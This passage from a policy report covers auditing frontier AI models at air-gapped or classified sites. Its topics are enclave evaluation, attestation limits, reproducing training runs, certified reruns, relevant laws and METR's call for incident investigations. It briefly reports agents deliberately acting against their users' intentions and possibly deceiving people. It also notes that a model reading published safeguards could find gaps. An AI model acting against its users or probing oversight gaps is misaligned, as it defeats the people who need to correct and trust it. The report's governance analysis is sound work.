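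The protection slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the cost, because the enclave needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the protected area. Most of the remaining overhead came from running without a GPU. Based on the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the four-core machine without an enclave.

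This speed is tolerable for short answers. Five hundred summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, take just under three hours. But some of the agents' transcripts in the OpenAI investigation ran to 3 million tokens. Generating one that long at 1.84 tokens a second would take about 19 days, compared with about four hours on the GPU. It would cost only $174, so speed is a bigger obstacle than cost.

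Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with protected memory, such as Nvidia's H100. They note, however, that this protection did not extend across several GPUs when they wrote in 2025, and the largest models do not fit on one.

Compression may also make the model less capable. The model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU on the GPU than in the enclave, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce with 500 questions each. An auditor who tests a compressed copy for a dangerous ability might miss something that the full model can do. The signed link between the two versions doesn't rule this out, because it only shows where the copy came from.

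The non-profit OpenMined had earlier run small pilots that combined secure enclaves with PySyft, its free software for letting outsiders run approved calculations on data they cannot see. Schnabl and colleagues credit OpenMined with using protected hardware for evaluation, but say its approach lacks generality and reproducibility. Their system is more general, but it has not handled a leading model yet either.

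### What an attestation leaves open

If the hardware is sound, an attestation proves which code ran, the hash of the weights it ran on, and the result it produced. That rules out some simple frauds, such as editing the score afterwards or running an easier test, and prevents accidental mix-ups between versions of a model. Because changing a single weight changes the hash, nobody can pass off an old result as belonging to an updated model. This fits Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

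Testing a model at a secure site or inside protected hardware does not show that the developer uses the same weights in its public service. Customers can check this if every reply comes from an enclave, but most services do not work that way, and few developers would choose to at many times the cost. Otherwise, somebody has to hash the weights on the machines that serve the public and compare the result with the hash of the tested weights. A match would cover only the weights, and the same model can behave differently with other standing instructions or without its filters.

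A genuine signature can also certify a poor test. In the prototype, the compressed model's MMLU score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when the researchers left out replies that their program could not read. Both scores are correct, but a reader who has only the hash and the score, and not the auditor's code, cannot tell which scoring rule was used. The system also releases one overall result without the model's answers, so nobody can follow up a strange reply unless both sides agree in advance to release a sample.

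Testing inside protected hardware depends on the security of the chip. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on such hardware, and Intel and AMD generally don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. Attestations help limit the damage because they identify the firmware, so a careful auditor can reject any version with a known weakness.

This matters more at an isolated site than it did for the prototype. In the prototype, Amazon made the protected hardware and ran the data centre, and both parties had to trust Amazon. At an isolated site, the developer would own the chip, could have unsupervised access to it in a locked room for months, and would have a strong interest in the result. An auditor should prefer a machine that arrived sealed from a supplier the developer did not choose and is kept in a room that neither side can enter alone.

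Another safeguard is to run the test on chips from several manufacturers and require all the results to agree. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. Suppose each of three chips has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. A cheat has to break all three to forge the result, with a chance of

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or one in 8,000. A thief needs only one broken chip to get the weights or the questions, and the chance of that is

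$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14.$$

An auditor should test the model on as many kinds of chip as possible when its weights are public, but a developer who keeps the weights secret will reasonably want to allow only one or two.

An air-gapped site faces a further difficulty because the auditor's program arrives encrypted and security staff cannot scan it. The developer can still inspect the public image that confines the program and limit the program's output. If the result is a whole number from 0 to 999, each run can reveal at most about 10 bits, so 1,000 runs could leak no more than about 1.2 kilobytes. That would protect the weights, but a short training secret might still fit, so the developer should also cap the number of runs.

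### Choosing between the two

The choice depends largely on who can be allowed to hold the weights and how freely the testers need to explore.

| Setting | Who holds the weights | How deep the test can go | What the testers can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified government site | The government has a full copy | As deep as the transfer terms allow, with secret questions and open-ended conversation | Often only that the test took place, unless officials prepare a less secret version |
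| Neutral body's secure site | The neutral body has a full copy | Equally deep, but probably without a government's most secret questions | Findings and terms of access, once the developer's secrets are out |
| Protected hardware at the developer's site | Only the developer has a readable copy | Whatever a program written in advance can measure | The signed result and hashes, plus any samples agreed beforehand |
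| Protected hardware at a neutral site | Only the developer has a readable copy, unless the chip fails | The same | The same, with less reason to suspect the chip's owner |

Protected hardware could let an auditor do more than send prompts and read replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an access level at which an evaluator can run any process on a model without copying its weights. An enclave could in principle provide this. The auditor's program could measure the model's internal activity, or look for signs of a backdoor in how its outputs respond to small changes. But people often find problems by noticing something odd and changing their plans. A sealed program can only do what it was written to do, so each new idea requires another program and another run.

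At a classified site, testers can change their plans as they go, but the developer has to trust the government with the model. That may be hard for a company in dispute with that government. While the NSA was using Mythos, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not drop some of its limits on military use. A government can also be a customer for the abilities it is testing, so the transfer terms should state whether the agency may keep its copy of the model and use it for other work.

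For a subject such as nuclear weapons, it would make sense to use both methods. Experts could question one version of the model freely at a classified site, then write a fixed test that covers what they found. The developer could run that test in protected hardware on every later version, without seeing the questions or sending out the weights again. The experts would need to repeat the open-ended testing periodically, because a fixed test will miss any danger that appears only in a newer model.

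## Reproducing a result from an isolated run

A developer may publish a score, a training method or a scientific finding that nobody outside its isolated site has reproduced. Someone who wants to reproduce it can repeat the whole training run, repeat part of it, rerun the reported tests, or test the scientific claim on a smaller model. This can take anywhere from a few hours of computing to as much computing as the original run, and the options that need less are often more useful.

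### Choosing what to reproduce

| What to reproduce | What must leave the boundary | Cost | What agreement shows | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Data, code, settings and weights, or only a verdict if the rerun takes place inside | At least as much computing as the original | The declared recipe leads to this model, or to one close to it | A false or incomplete record, or different rounding |
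| One stretch | Only a verdict, if the replay takes place inside | About 1% of the original computing for 1% of the steps | The developer recorded this stretch correctly | The same, or a hardware fault |
| The test scores | Prompts, settings and the result for each question | Usually hours or days on a few machines | This checkpoint earns this score under these conditions | Another checkpoint, another setting, or chance |
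| The claim, on a smaller model | A full description of the method | Whatever the second team can afford | The finding does not depend on the developer's site or staff | The claim is wrong, holds only for larger models, or came with an incomplete description |

A customer who doubts a published score needs somebody to repeat the tests. A regulator who suspects undeclared training data should ask for replays of stretches of training that the developer could not predict. Repeating the whole run instead would expose a change to any single step if the arithmetic is exact, but this advantage rarely justifies paying for the training twice unless the model is small.

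Other scientists usually do best to train a smaller model, partly because it can take so little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the tokens, needs a ten-thousandth of the computing. However, some effects appear only in large models, and others fade as models grow. A second team can partly guard against this by training models of several sizes. If the effect shrinks steadily as the models get larger, finding it in the smallest one is weak evidence that it exists in the developer's model.

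### Deciding whether two results match

Rounding can make two honest runs give different results, so a second team needs to know how much such runs normally differ. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which describes experiments with language models whose weights take only two values, reports that the loss differed by up to about 0.02 nats (a common unit for loss) between reruns with the same settings and seed. A rise of that size means the model assigns about 2% less probability to the correct next token, on average. In one less stable setup, rounding could determine whether a run stalled, so a failed rerun does not prove that the developer made up its result.

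Other models will have a different spread. A developer could measure its own by training a small model several times with the same seed and releasing the final losses, which are only a few numbers. If the reruns differ by 0.02 nats, a claimed improvement of 0.01 needs many runs to confirm.

Test scores also vary, for reasons developers seldom record. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an exact repeat requires, including the hash of the checkpoint, the exact bytes of every prompt, the software versions, the number and type of GPUs, the random-number state, and the program that extracts the answer. It also includes the other requests the machine was processing at the time, because a different mix can change how the chip groups its sums. Two runs that match on every item can still differ if one operation is nondeterministic, but the list helps to find out why. A record of these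 items is small enough to take out of any isolated site, though the developer may want to withhold details of how it runs its models.

When an exact match is out of reach, the results for individual questions are much more informative than the totals. Suppose a developer reports 62% on a 500-question test and a second team gets 60%. The two runs differ on 40 questions, of which the developer's run alone got 25 right and the second team's alone got 15. If chance decided all 40, the gap between those two numbers would typically be about

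$$\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3,$$

and a gap of 10 or more would occur about 15% of the time. The lower score is therefore poor evidence of a false report. If the runs had differed on only 10 questions, all in the developer's favour, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The totals would be the same in both cases. A developer that keeps its questions secret can still number them and release a list of right and wrong answers.

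### Open-1B, the fully open case

Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B in September 2026 with its checkpoints, its data, its training code and a hash of the training state at every step. To get exactly the same results on different machines, they fixed the order of the sums, the data and the communication between GPUs.

Every GPU adds its numbers in the same order, even where another order would be faster. The training text is split into one numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows, and each GPU processes the windows that match its own number. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes a window, but each step still uses the same windows.

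The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the software adds the gradients from the eight GPUs in ascending order and takes their average. It then combines the six averages, $g_1$ to $g_6$, in fixed pairs:

$$\bigl[(g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)\bigr]+(g_5+g_6).$$

A single computer can follow the same pattern by working through the 48 GPUs' shares one after another and adding the results in the same pairs. To compute an average, an ordinary processor divides, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the answers can differ in the last digit. Donaghy and colleagues therefore made every machine multiply by the rounded reciprocal.

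Anyone with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can replay a step and compare the hash. A typical step covers 4.7 million tokens. One of the cluster's H100 GPUs would process about 5,300 tokens a second, so it would need roughly 15 minutes to replay a step that the whole cluster finished in 28 seconds. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take that GPU about 2.4 years. But the checkpoints divide the run into about 810 intervals that can be replayed in parallel, so 810 volunteers with one H100 each could finish in little more than a day. Home computers would take much longer.

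Engineering problems interrupted the training run several times, and the cluster repeated some steps after each restart from an earlier checkpoint. The team compared the new hashes of those steps with the old ones to confirm that the restart had worked. Any developer that hashes its steps could keep the same evidence.

The method made training much slower, as the team found by running the same model with ordinary software on the same six machines.

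| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | None |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash of every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

The main slowdown Donaghy and colleagues report is about five times, but that excludes the hashes an audit needs, which raise it to 6.7 times. They expect to remove most of the added slowdown by computing the hashes on the GPUs. On one machine, without hashing, the slowdown was 6.8 times. It was smaller on six machines because the cluster's slow network delayed the ordinary software more. A leading developer with a faster network might therefore see a larger slowdown than these figures suggest.

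Model quality also fell. The team used 8-bit numbers to recover some speed, and the final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than in the ordinary 16-bit version, a gap ten times the spread between reruns in the two-value experiments. Partly because of the slowdown, the team trained Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

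The library that does the arithmetic belongs to Gensyn, the company that trained the model, and the team describes it as proprietary. A volunteer can run the check, but accepting a match as evidence requires some trust in that library. A sceptic would want a second implementation of the same rules, written by somebody else.

### Open-1B's methods with secret data and weights

The fixed arithmetic would still work if a developer kept its data and weights secret, and it might be more valuable at an isolated site than in public. ReplayAudit, the system for auditing fine-tuning, requires the auditor to use the same type of chip as the developer. With Open-1B's approach, the auditor could bring in a different make of machine, which the developer would have had no reason to prepare in advance. The hashes could also leave the site, because they are so small.

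A crowd of volunteers could not replay an isolated run from hashes alone, because a replay requires the underlying data and weights. A few vetted auditors would have to replay a sample instead. The public also could not search the training text for bias. Donaghy and colleagues claim that their audit lets people know for certain which biases may be present, but people would need to read the declared data to do so.

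The ordinary machine would also have to be replaced, because a full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 14 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Few leading developers would accept a slowdown of five times or more, which would turn a three-month run into one of more than a year.

Imitating the developer's chips may take fewer resources than changing how they calculate. Xia and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. An exact replay would also have to reproduce the other operations, the order of the data and the communication between machines.

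### A stored copy of the web

A stored copy of the web makes a run easier to repeat because the pages stay the same, and the benefit grows with the number of pages a task involves. Suppose a task involves reading 50 live pages and 1% of pages change before a second team repeats it. The chance that all 50 are the same is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61,$$

and a task that involves 200 pages has only a 13% chance. If the two teams get different results, they cannot tell whether the web or the model was responsible.

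If the model searches a stored copy of web pages instead of the live web, a second team inside the boundary can give it the same pages through the same search software. Any remaining difference in the results must then come from something else, such as the random choices the model makes as it writes. The team can reduce that randomness by fixing the seed. A developer can get this advantage by training offline, even without an air gap. An outside team could also use a copy of the stored pages, if the developer is willing and legally able to share them.

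But a store helps only if someone has recorded which version each run used. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives an example from research on hidden marks in generated text. Earlier work had used C4, a public collection of web pages, without recording which revision. The later study could check the saved files against their hashes, but it could not regenerate the text because its recipe could not recover the original versions of C4 and the model.

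A cache is not always a dependable record. In its help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI advises customers against relying on the feature's stored pages for "audit-grade evidence" or for guaranteed access to a particular page. That feature is separate from the store OpenAI uses in training, but it shows that a cache built for convenience may not meet an auditor's needs.

TRACE, a project at several American universities that certifies research computations, notes in *Barriers to Transparency* that privacy rules or a website's terms of use may also prevent researchers from preserving data. It gives the European right to erasure as an example. A developer that has to delete pages should record which entries it removed and when, so that a second team knows where its run may differ.

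Repeating the conditions exactly also repeats their faults. If the stored pages about a company are all favourable, both teams may find that the model recommends that company. A third team with its own collection of pages could discover the mistake, and a test on the live web could also reveal it.

### Certified reruns on confidential data

Economists have long faced a similar problem. Governments let accredited researchers study tax, income or health records inside a secure computing environment, but a journal's reviewers usually cannot enter it to check the results. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a trusted third party run the author's code on the confidential data and certify the outcome.

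Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded cascad, a French non-profit agency that checks whether research results can be reproduced. It works with CASD, a French public data centre that holds confidential records from government departments, the national statistics institute and the central bank. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the author supplies the paper, the code, and a list of the datasets and software versions. A cascad reviewer, accredited by France's statistical confidentiality committee, then gets temporary access to a virtual machine containing the code and data. CASD keeps this machine separate from the author's research environment.

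The reviewer runs the code and checks whether its output matches every number in the paper's tables and every curve in its figures. The author then receives a certificate. The process takes 15 to 30 days and costs €500. Each certification after a project's first costs an additional €2,000 for the secure environment. CASD reports more than 30 certifications so far.

Such checks find many problems. Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, describes a project in which 168 research teams analysed the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad ran the teams' own code on the same data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Pérignon writes that rebuilding the author's computing environment is one of the hardest and slowest parts of the work. An isolated site makes this easier because its library of fixed software versions already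 records most of what the reviewer would have to reconstruct.

When Cascad works for a journal, its report lists the differences it finds, and the journal's data editor decides whether they matter. The same division of work would suit AI, where somebody has to decide how large a difference to accept. For example, an agency could report that a score came out two points lower and leave a regulator to decide whether that is acceptable.

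### When a rerun costs a training budget

Pérignon cites an estimate that checking an economics paper costs $763 on average if each of 12 leading journals has its own team, and $330 if they share one. Repeating a leading training run would cost more than a million times as much, at Delaney and Acharya's estimate of close to $1 billion. Sharing a team would save little, because most of the cost would be for computing, which has to be paid for again with every rerun.

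The French model therefore applies only to parts of a developer's work. An agency could rerun the reported tests, repeat the smaller experiments behind a research paper, and replay a few stretches of the main run. Replaying even 1% of a $1 billion run would cost about $10 million, so the developer would probably have to supply the computing power.

A second difference may be harder to address. CASD holds the data but did not write the paper and gains nothing if the result is confirmed, whereas an AI developer holds the data, owns the computers and made the claim. A certificate would be much less credible if the developer's staff ran the code and handed the agency the output. The agency would need its own people inside the boundary and a part of the cluster that the developer could not alter during the rerun.

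*Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes how the Bank of Portugal's research data laboratory gives outsiders deliberately altered data. They write and test their code on it, and the bank's staff then run the finished code on the original data. An AI auditor could similarly develop a test on an openly published model and send it to an isolated site to be run on the secret one, without anyone visiting. This arrangement would be less reliable than the bank's because the developer's staff may have a large stake in the result, while the bank's staff have no stake in what an economist finds. Running the test in protected hardware would reduce the need to trust the developer's staff.

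When repeating a computation is impractical, another option is to certify the original while it runs. TRACE proposes this for work that uses restricted or short-lived data, or very large computers. The system that performs the work signs a record of it, which gives readers some evidence of what happened without a rerun. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for such records.

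*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for machine-learning papers. The signed record would contain hashes of the code and settings, a description of the hardware, the reported scores, and the processor time and memory used. The software that compiles it could record the dataset's size but could not read the data. This would make it hard to change a score after the run or to report one from a run that never took place.

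How far a signature can be trusted depends on how independent the machine's controller is of the people reporting the result. A university's computing centre can vouch for a visiting researcher because it has little to gain from the result, but a developer that signs records from its own cluster is vouching for itself. If the developer rents the cluster, the owner could sign instead, although an owner that has also invested in the developer would be a poor choice.

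### The shortage of computing power

Even if a developer published everything, including the data, the weights and a perfect record of the run, very few outsiders could repeat it. Training Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, took about 1.1 million chip-days at the speed assumed earlier. A group with 48 chips, the number used to train Open-1B, would need about 63 years. If the arithmetic were five times slower, it would need more than 300 years.

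The gap in computing power between companies and universities has long been growing. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models and identified those that used the most computing for their time. University laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81%. Among 2,333 papers presented at a leading conference in 2021, teams with authors from industry reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

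Money explains only part of the gap. Large clusters also break down often and need specialist engineers to run them, while doctoral students tend to work alone or in small teams. These figures stop in 2022, so they describe how the gap arose but not how large it is now.

Outsiders study what they can afford to run. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about it and related models at one conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Publishing weights can therefore draw a lot of scrutiny to a finished model, but it draws much less to the training, which costs far more to repeat than a few experiments on the finished model.

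Waiting for computing to become cheaper helps with some of this, but TRACE notes that the owners of large research computers eventually retire them. If an exact replay needs the developer's type of chip, the last working cluster of that type may be gone before a university can afford one. Arithmetic that gives the same answer on any machine, as Open-1B's does, would keep the replay possible.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend publicly funded computing for universities, with priority for work on safety, security and how large models function. A developer could also set aside some of its own computing for outsiders. If it set aside 1% of the 1.1 million chip-days in the run, they would have 11,000 chip-days. They could use these to replay about 1% of the run, or to train eight models the size of Open-1B, even at its reduced speed, and test the developer's scientific claims. If the chips are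 inside the developer's own boundary, the outsiders also need control over what runs on them.

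## Setting rules that keep audit possible under strict security

So far, outsiders have worked inside a leading developer's offices only at the developer's invitation. A law could require developers to let them in. The main rules in Europe, California and New York already deal with both security and outside scrutiny, but none has terms for an air-gapped or classified site, so developers and auditors have to work out for themselves how the security and scrutiny duties fit together.

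### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies.

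The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to set a security goal that names the "threat actors" its defences are "intended to protect against". The goal must cover insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The SL5 Task Force assumes an attacker with a hundred times as many people and roughly a thousand times the budget, so the Code's minimum does not call for an air gap. A developer that expects stronger attackers must plan for them, and it may use measures not on the Code's list if they work as well.

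The Code gives outside evaluators fairly generous terms. They should get adequate access to the model, including its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with relevant training data and enough computing power to repeat tests. They keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties. Isolation does not weaken these terms, but it makes four of the Code's provisions awkward to apply.

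- **Inspection of tests.** A developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's replies "without express permission from the evaluators". An air-gapped site inspects everything that leaves. The evaluators should therefore agree in writing to a security scan and nothing more.
- **Background checks.** The Code expects them for employees and contractors who might reach unreleased weights, and its access terms for evaluators leave that rule in force.
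- **The search for evaluators.** A developer can go without outsiders if it looked early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. If a site's own clearance takes six months, nobody new can qualify in that time, and the exemption could become routine.
- **Security reviews.** The Code calls for outside review of security "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a strong security team could reasonably conclude that it needs no outsider to check the air gap.

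The exemption for failed searches is the most worrying of these, because a developer could trigger it by tightening its own entry rules. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, could address this by asking whether candidates were rejected for lacking competence or only for lacking clearance.

The AI Office sees much more than the public does. By the time a model goes on the EU market, the developer must give the office a report on it. The developer may redact only what national security law requires, even if the report contains trade secrets. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which any outbound link could carry. If 2% of an evaluation's transcripts show a problem, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including one, so the office should use its right to ask for more.

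At a classified site, the national security exception could remove much of the report, and the Code doesn't assign anyone to check whether the law required each omission. The report is also due only when the developer puts the model on the market, so a model that never leaves the site may never need one, even though the Code also calls for managing risks during development.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

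Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. It may request access through APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send prompts to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

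The Act as adopted allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An API cannot work across a strict air gap, so the Commission would have to rely on "further appropriate technical means", which could include a terminal inside the site. But Article 92 does not mention entering a data centre, and many of the largest data centres are outside the EU. For a site in Texas, the Commission's main leverage is the fine and the developer's wish to sell in Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover most classified sites.

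### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to a summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That wording covers tampering as well as theft, and a developer could meet the requirement by describing an air gap.

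The law also covers models that are never released. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the framework must assess catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. On this point California is ahead of the EU, which doesn't require reports until a model reaches the market.

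But SB 53 does not require an audit. Developers only have to disclose what part, if any, outside evaluators played. An earlier draft would have required annual audits, but the legislature dropped the requirement. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that without outside checks the state will catch only egregious cases. A developer could write that it does almost nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. The objection is stronger for an isolated site than for a connected one, because outsiders can at least probe a public service but cannot detect an undeclared cable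 across an air gap described in a framework.

Redaction is easier than under the EU Code. The law firm ZwillGen lists the permitted grounds as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor could therefore ask to see the original three years later. If the developer had also filed a hash of the original when redacting it, the auditor could check that nobody had changed it since.

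*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) reviews the law a year after it passed. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. The review concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape the system for years. California could make a modest improvement by requiring any developer that claims isolation to state which kind it means and list the permitted boundary crossings.

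New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for requiring "reasonable safety protocols", a standard of quality that California's SB 53 lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and places an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it does not require an outside audit. Ziosi counts New York and Illinois as the first states to follow California's model.

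### The White House Accord and Anthropic's proposals

The broadest commitment to outside audit at the federal level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

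Under the Accord, an external auditor carries out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could therefore find that a weak control operates as intended and report no fault. The commitment covers training, so it includes isolated clusters, but the Accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Trump told reporters that companies should police themselves.

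In September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with some. Amodei also wants binding rules, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

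"Employee-like" access is clear enough where all employees have similar access, but an SL5 site would have five grades of employee, most of whom need an escort. An embedded evaluator at the lowest grade might see less than a visiting auditor does now. A law should therefore name the records and rooms an evaluator can access, or tie the evaluator's access to that of staff in a particular job, such as the engineers who run the training.

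An earlier draft bill from Anthropic gives some idea of how such rules might work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. Companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws.

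The 72-hour rule would conflict with the exit checks at a sealed site. If security staff take two weeks to clear an evaluator's notes, the evaluator has to break either the law or the site's rules. The simplest remedy is to guarantee evaluators a line to the department, on which the developer can log messages but not delay them. The line would only need to carry a few paragraphs.

Safety advocates criticized the draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside the company also responded coolly to Amodei's November outline.

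Karpf (2026) made a more basic objection to the September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. That is a good reason to check who would gain from each clause, but it does not show that embedded evaluators are a bad idea, and a rule that binds Anthropic's competitors would bind Anthropic too. The payment clause deserves the most suspicion, because an evaluator whose fee is safe this year may still want to be hired next year.

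Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for that weakness. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw accreditation. Governments could also make audits a condition of buying AI, especially for defence and health. This last measure looks the most promising for isolated sites, where the government is often the customer and could write the auditor's right of entry into the contract.

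The same paper expresses hope that its two highest assurance levels will become feasible during 2027, assuming large investments soon after January 2026. A law passed now should not require those levels by a fixed date, but it could require developers to keep the records that such audits would need. Keeping records would cost much less, and they would still be useful if the audit methods arrive late.

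### METR's call for incident investigations

A periodic audit might miss the most important events because they happen between visits. After the July 2026 incident, METR called for a standing process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, under this process, independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

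The investigators would ask what happened, including whether the agent deceived people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR's own investigation at OpenAI had to leave out most of the work on cause and remedy.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to count similar behaviour in the training data. For a thorough inquiry, it also suggests retraining with parts of the data removed. All of this is possible inside an air gap with enough computing power. Suppose a run produced 10 million transcripts of 100,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total. At 400 million tokens a minute, the fastest rate OpenAI allowed METR,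 one pass through them would take about 42 hours. To avoid repeating the whole run, the developer could retrain from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared and leave out the suspected tasks.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first report to give the public the basic facts sooner. It has no power to require either. A law could give investigators that power, as it does in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a site and demand records. The Board lets manufacturers contribute engineers but writes the conclusions itself. It may not release cockpit recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. A similar rule for a model's written reasoning would protect most of the developer's secrets and still let readers see the important passages.

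### Secret arrangements between governments and developers

There may be rules that outsiders cannot read. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and the companies were proposing ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts.

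There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. An attacker, or a model, that reads a published list of safeguards can work out what the defenders are not watching for. Companies may admit weaknesses more readily if rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers will not see the admission. Officials may also be acting on intelligence about a particular thief, which they could not reveal without losing the source. If a government had to publish before acting, it would sometimes act too late.

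But nobody outside can judge whether the measures are adequate, apply equally to every company, or are carried out at all. Secrecy would also protect the interests of both sides. The companies want contracts and the government wants to use the models, so both might prefer to quietly weaken a safeguard that would delay a model an agency needs.

Whether a fact should be kept secret depends on how useful it would be to an attacker. The legal basis for the administration's testing framework and the names of the participating companies would be almost useless to one, yet the administration has resisted disclosing even these. That weakens the security argument for keeping the whole framework secret, but not for keeping its technical details secret.

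Congress already has members and staff who may read classified material, and government agencies have inspectors general. Either group could check a secret measure and publish a single sentence on whether it exists and works. Each measure could also expire after a year unless officials renewed it before a cleared committee, which would prevent a temporary response to an emergency from becoming permanent law without review.

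### Checking training between rival states

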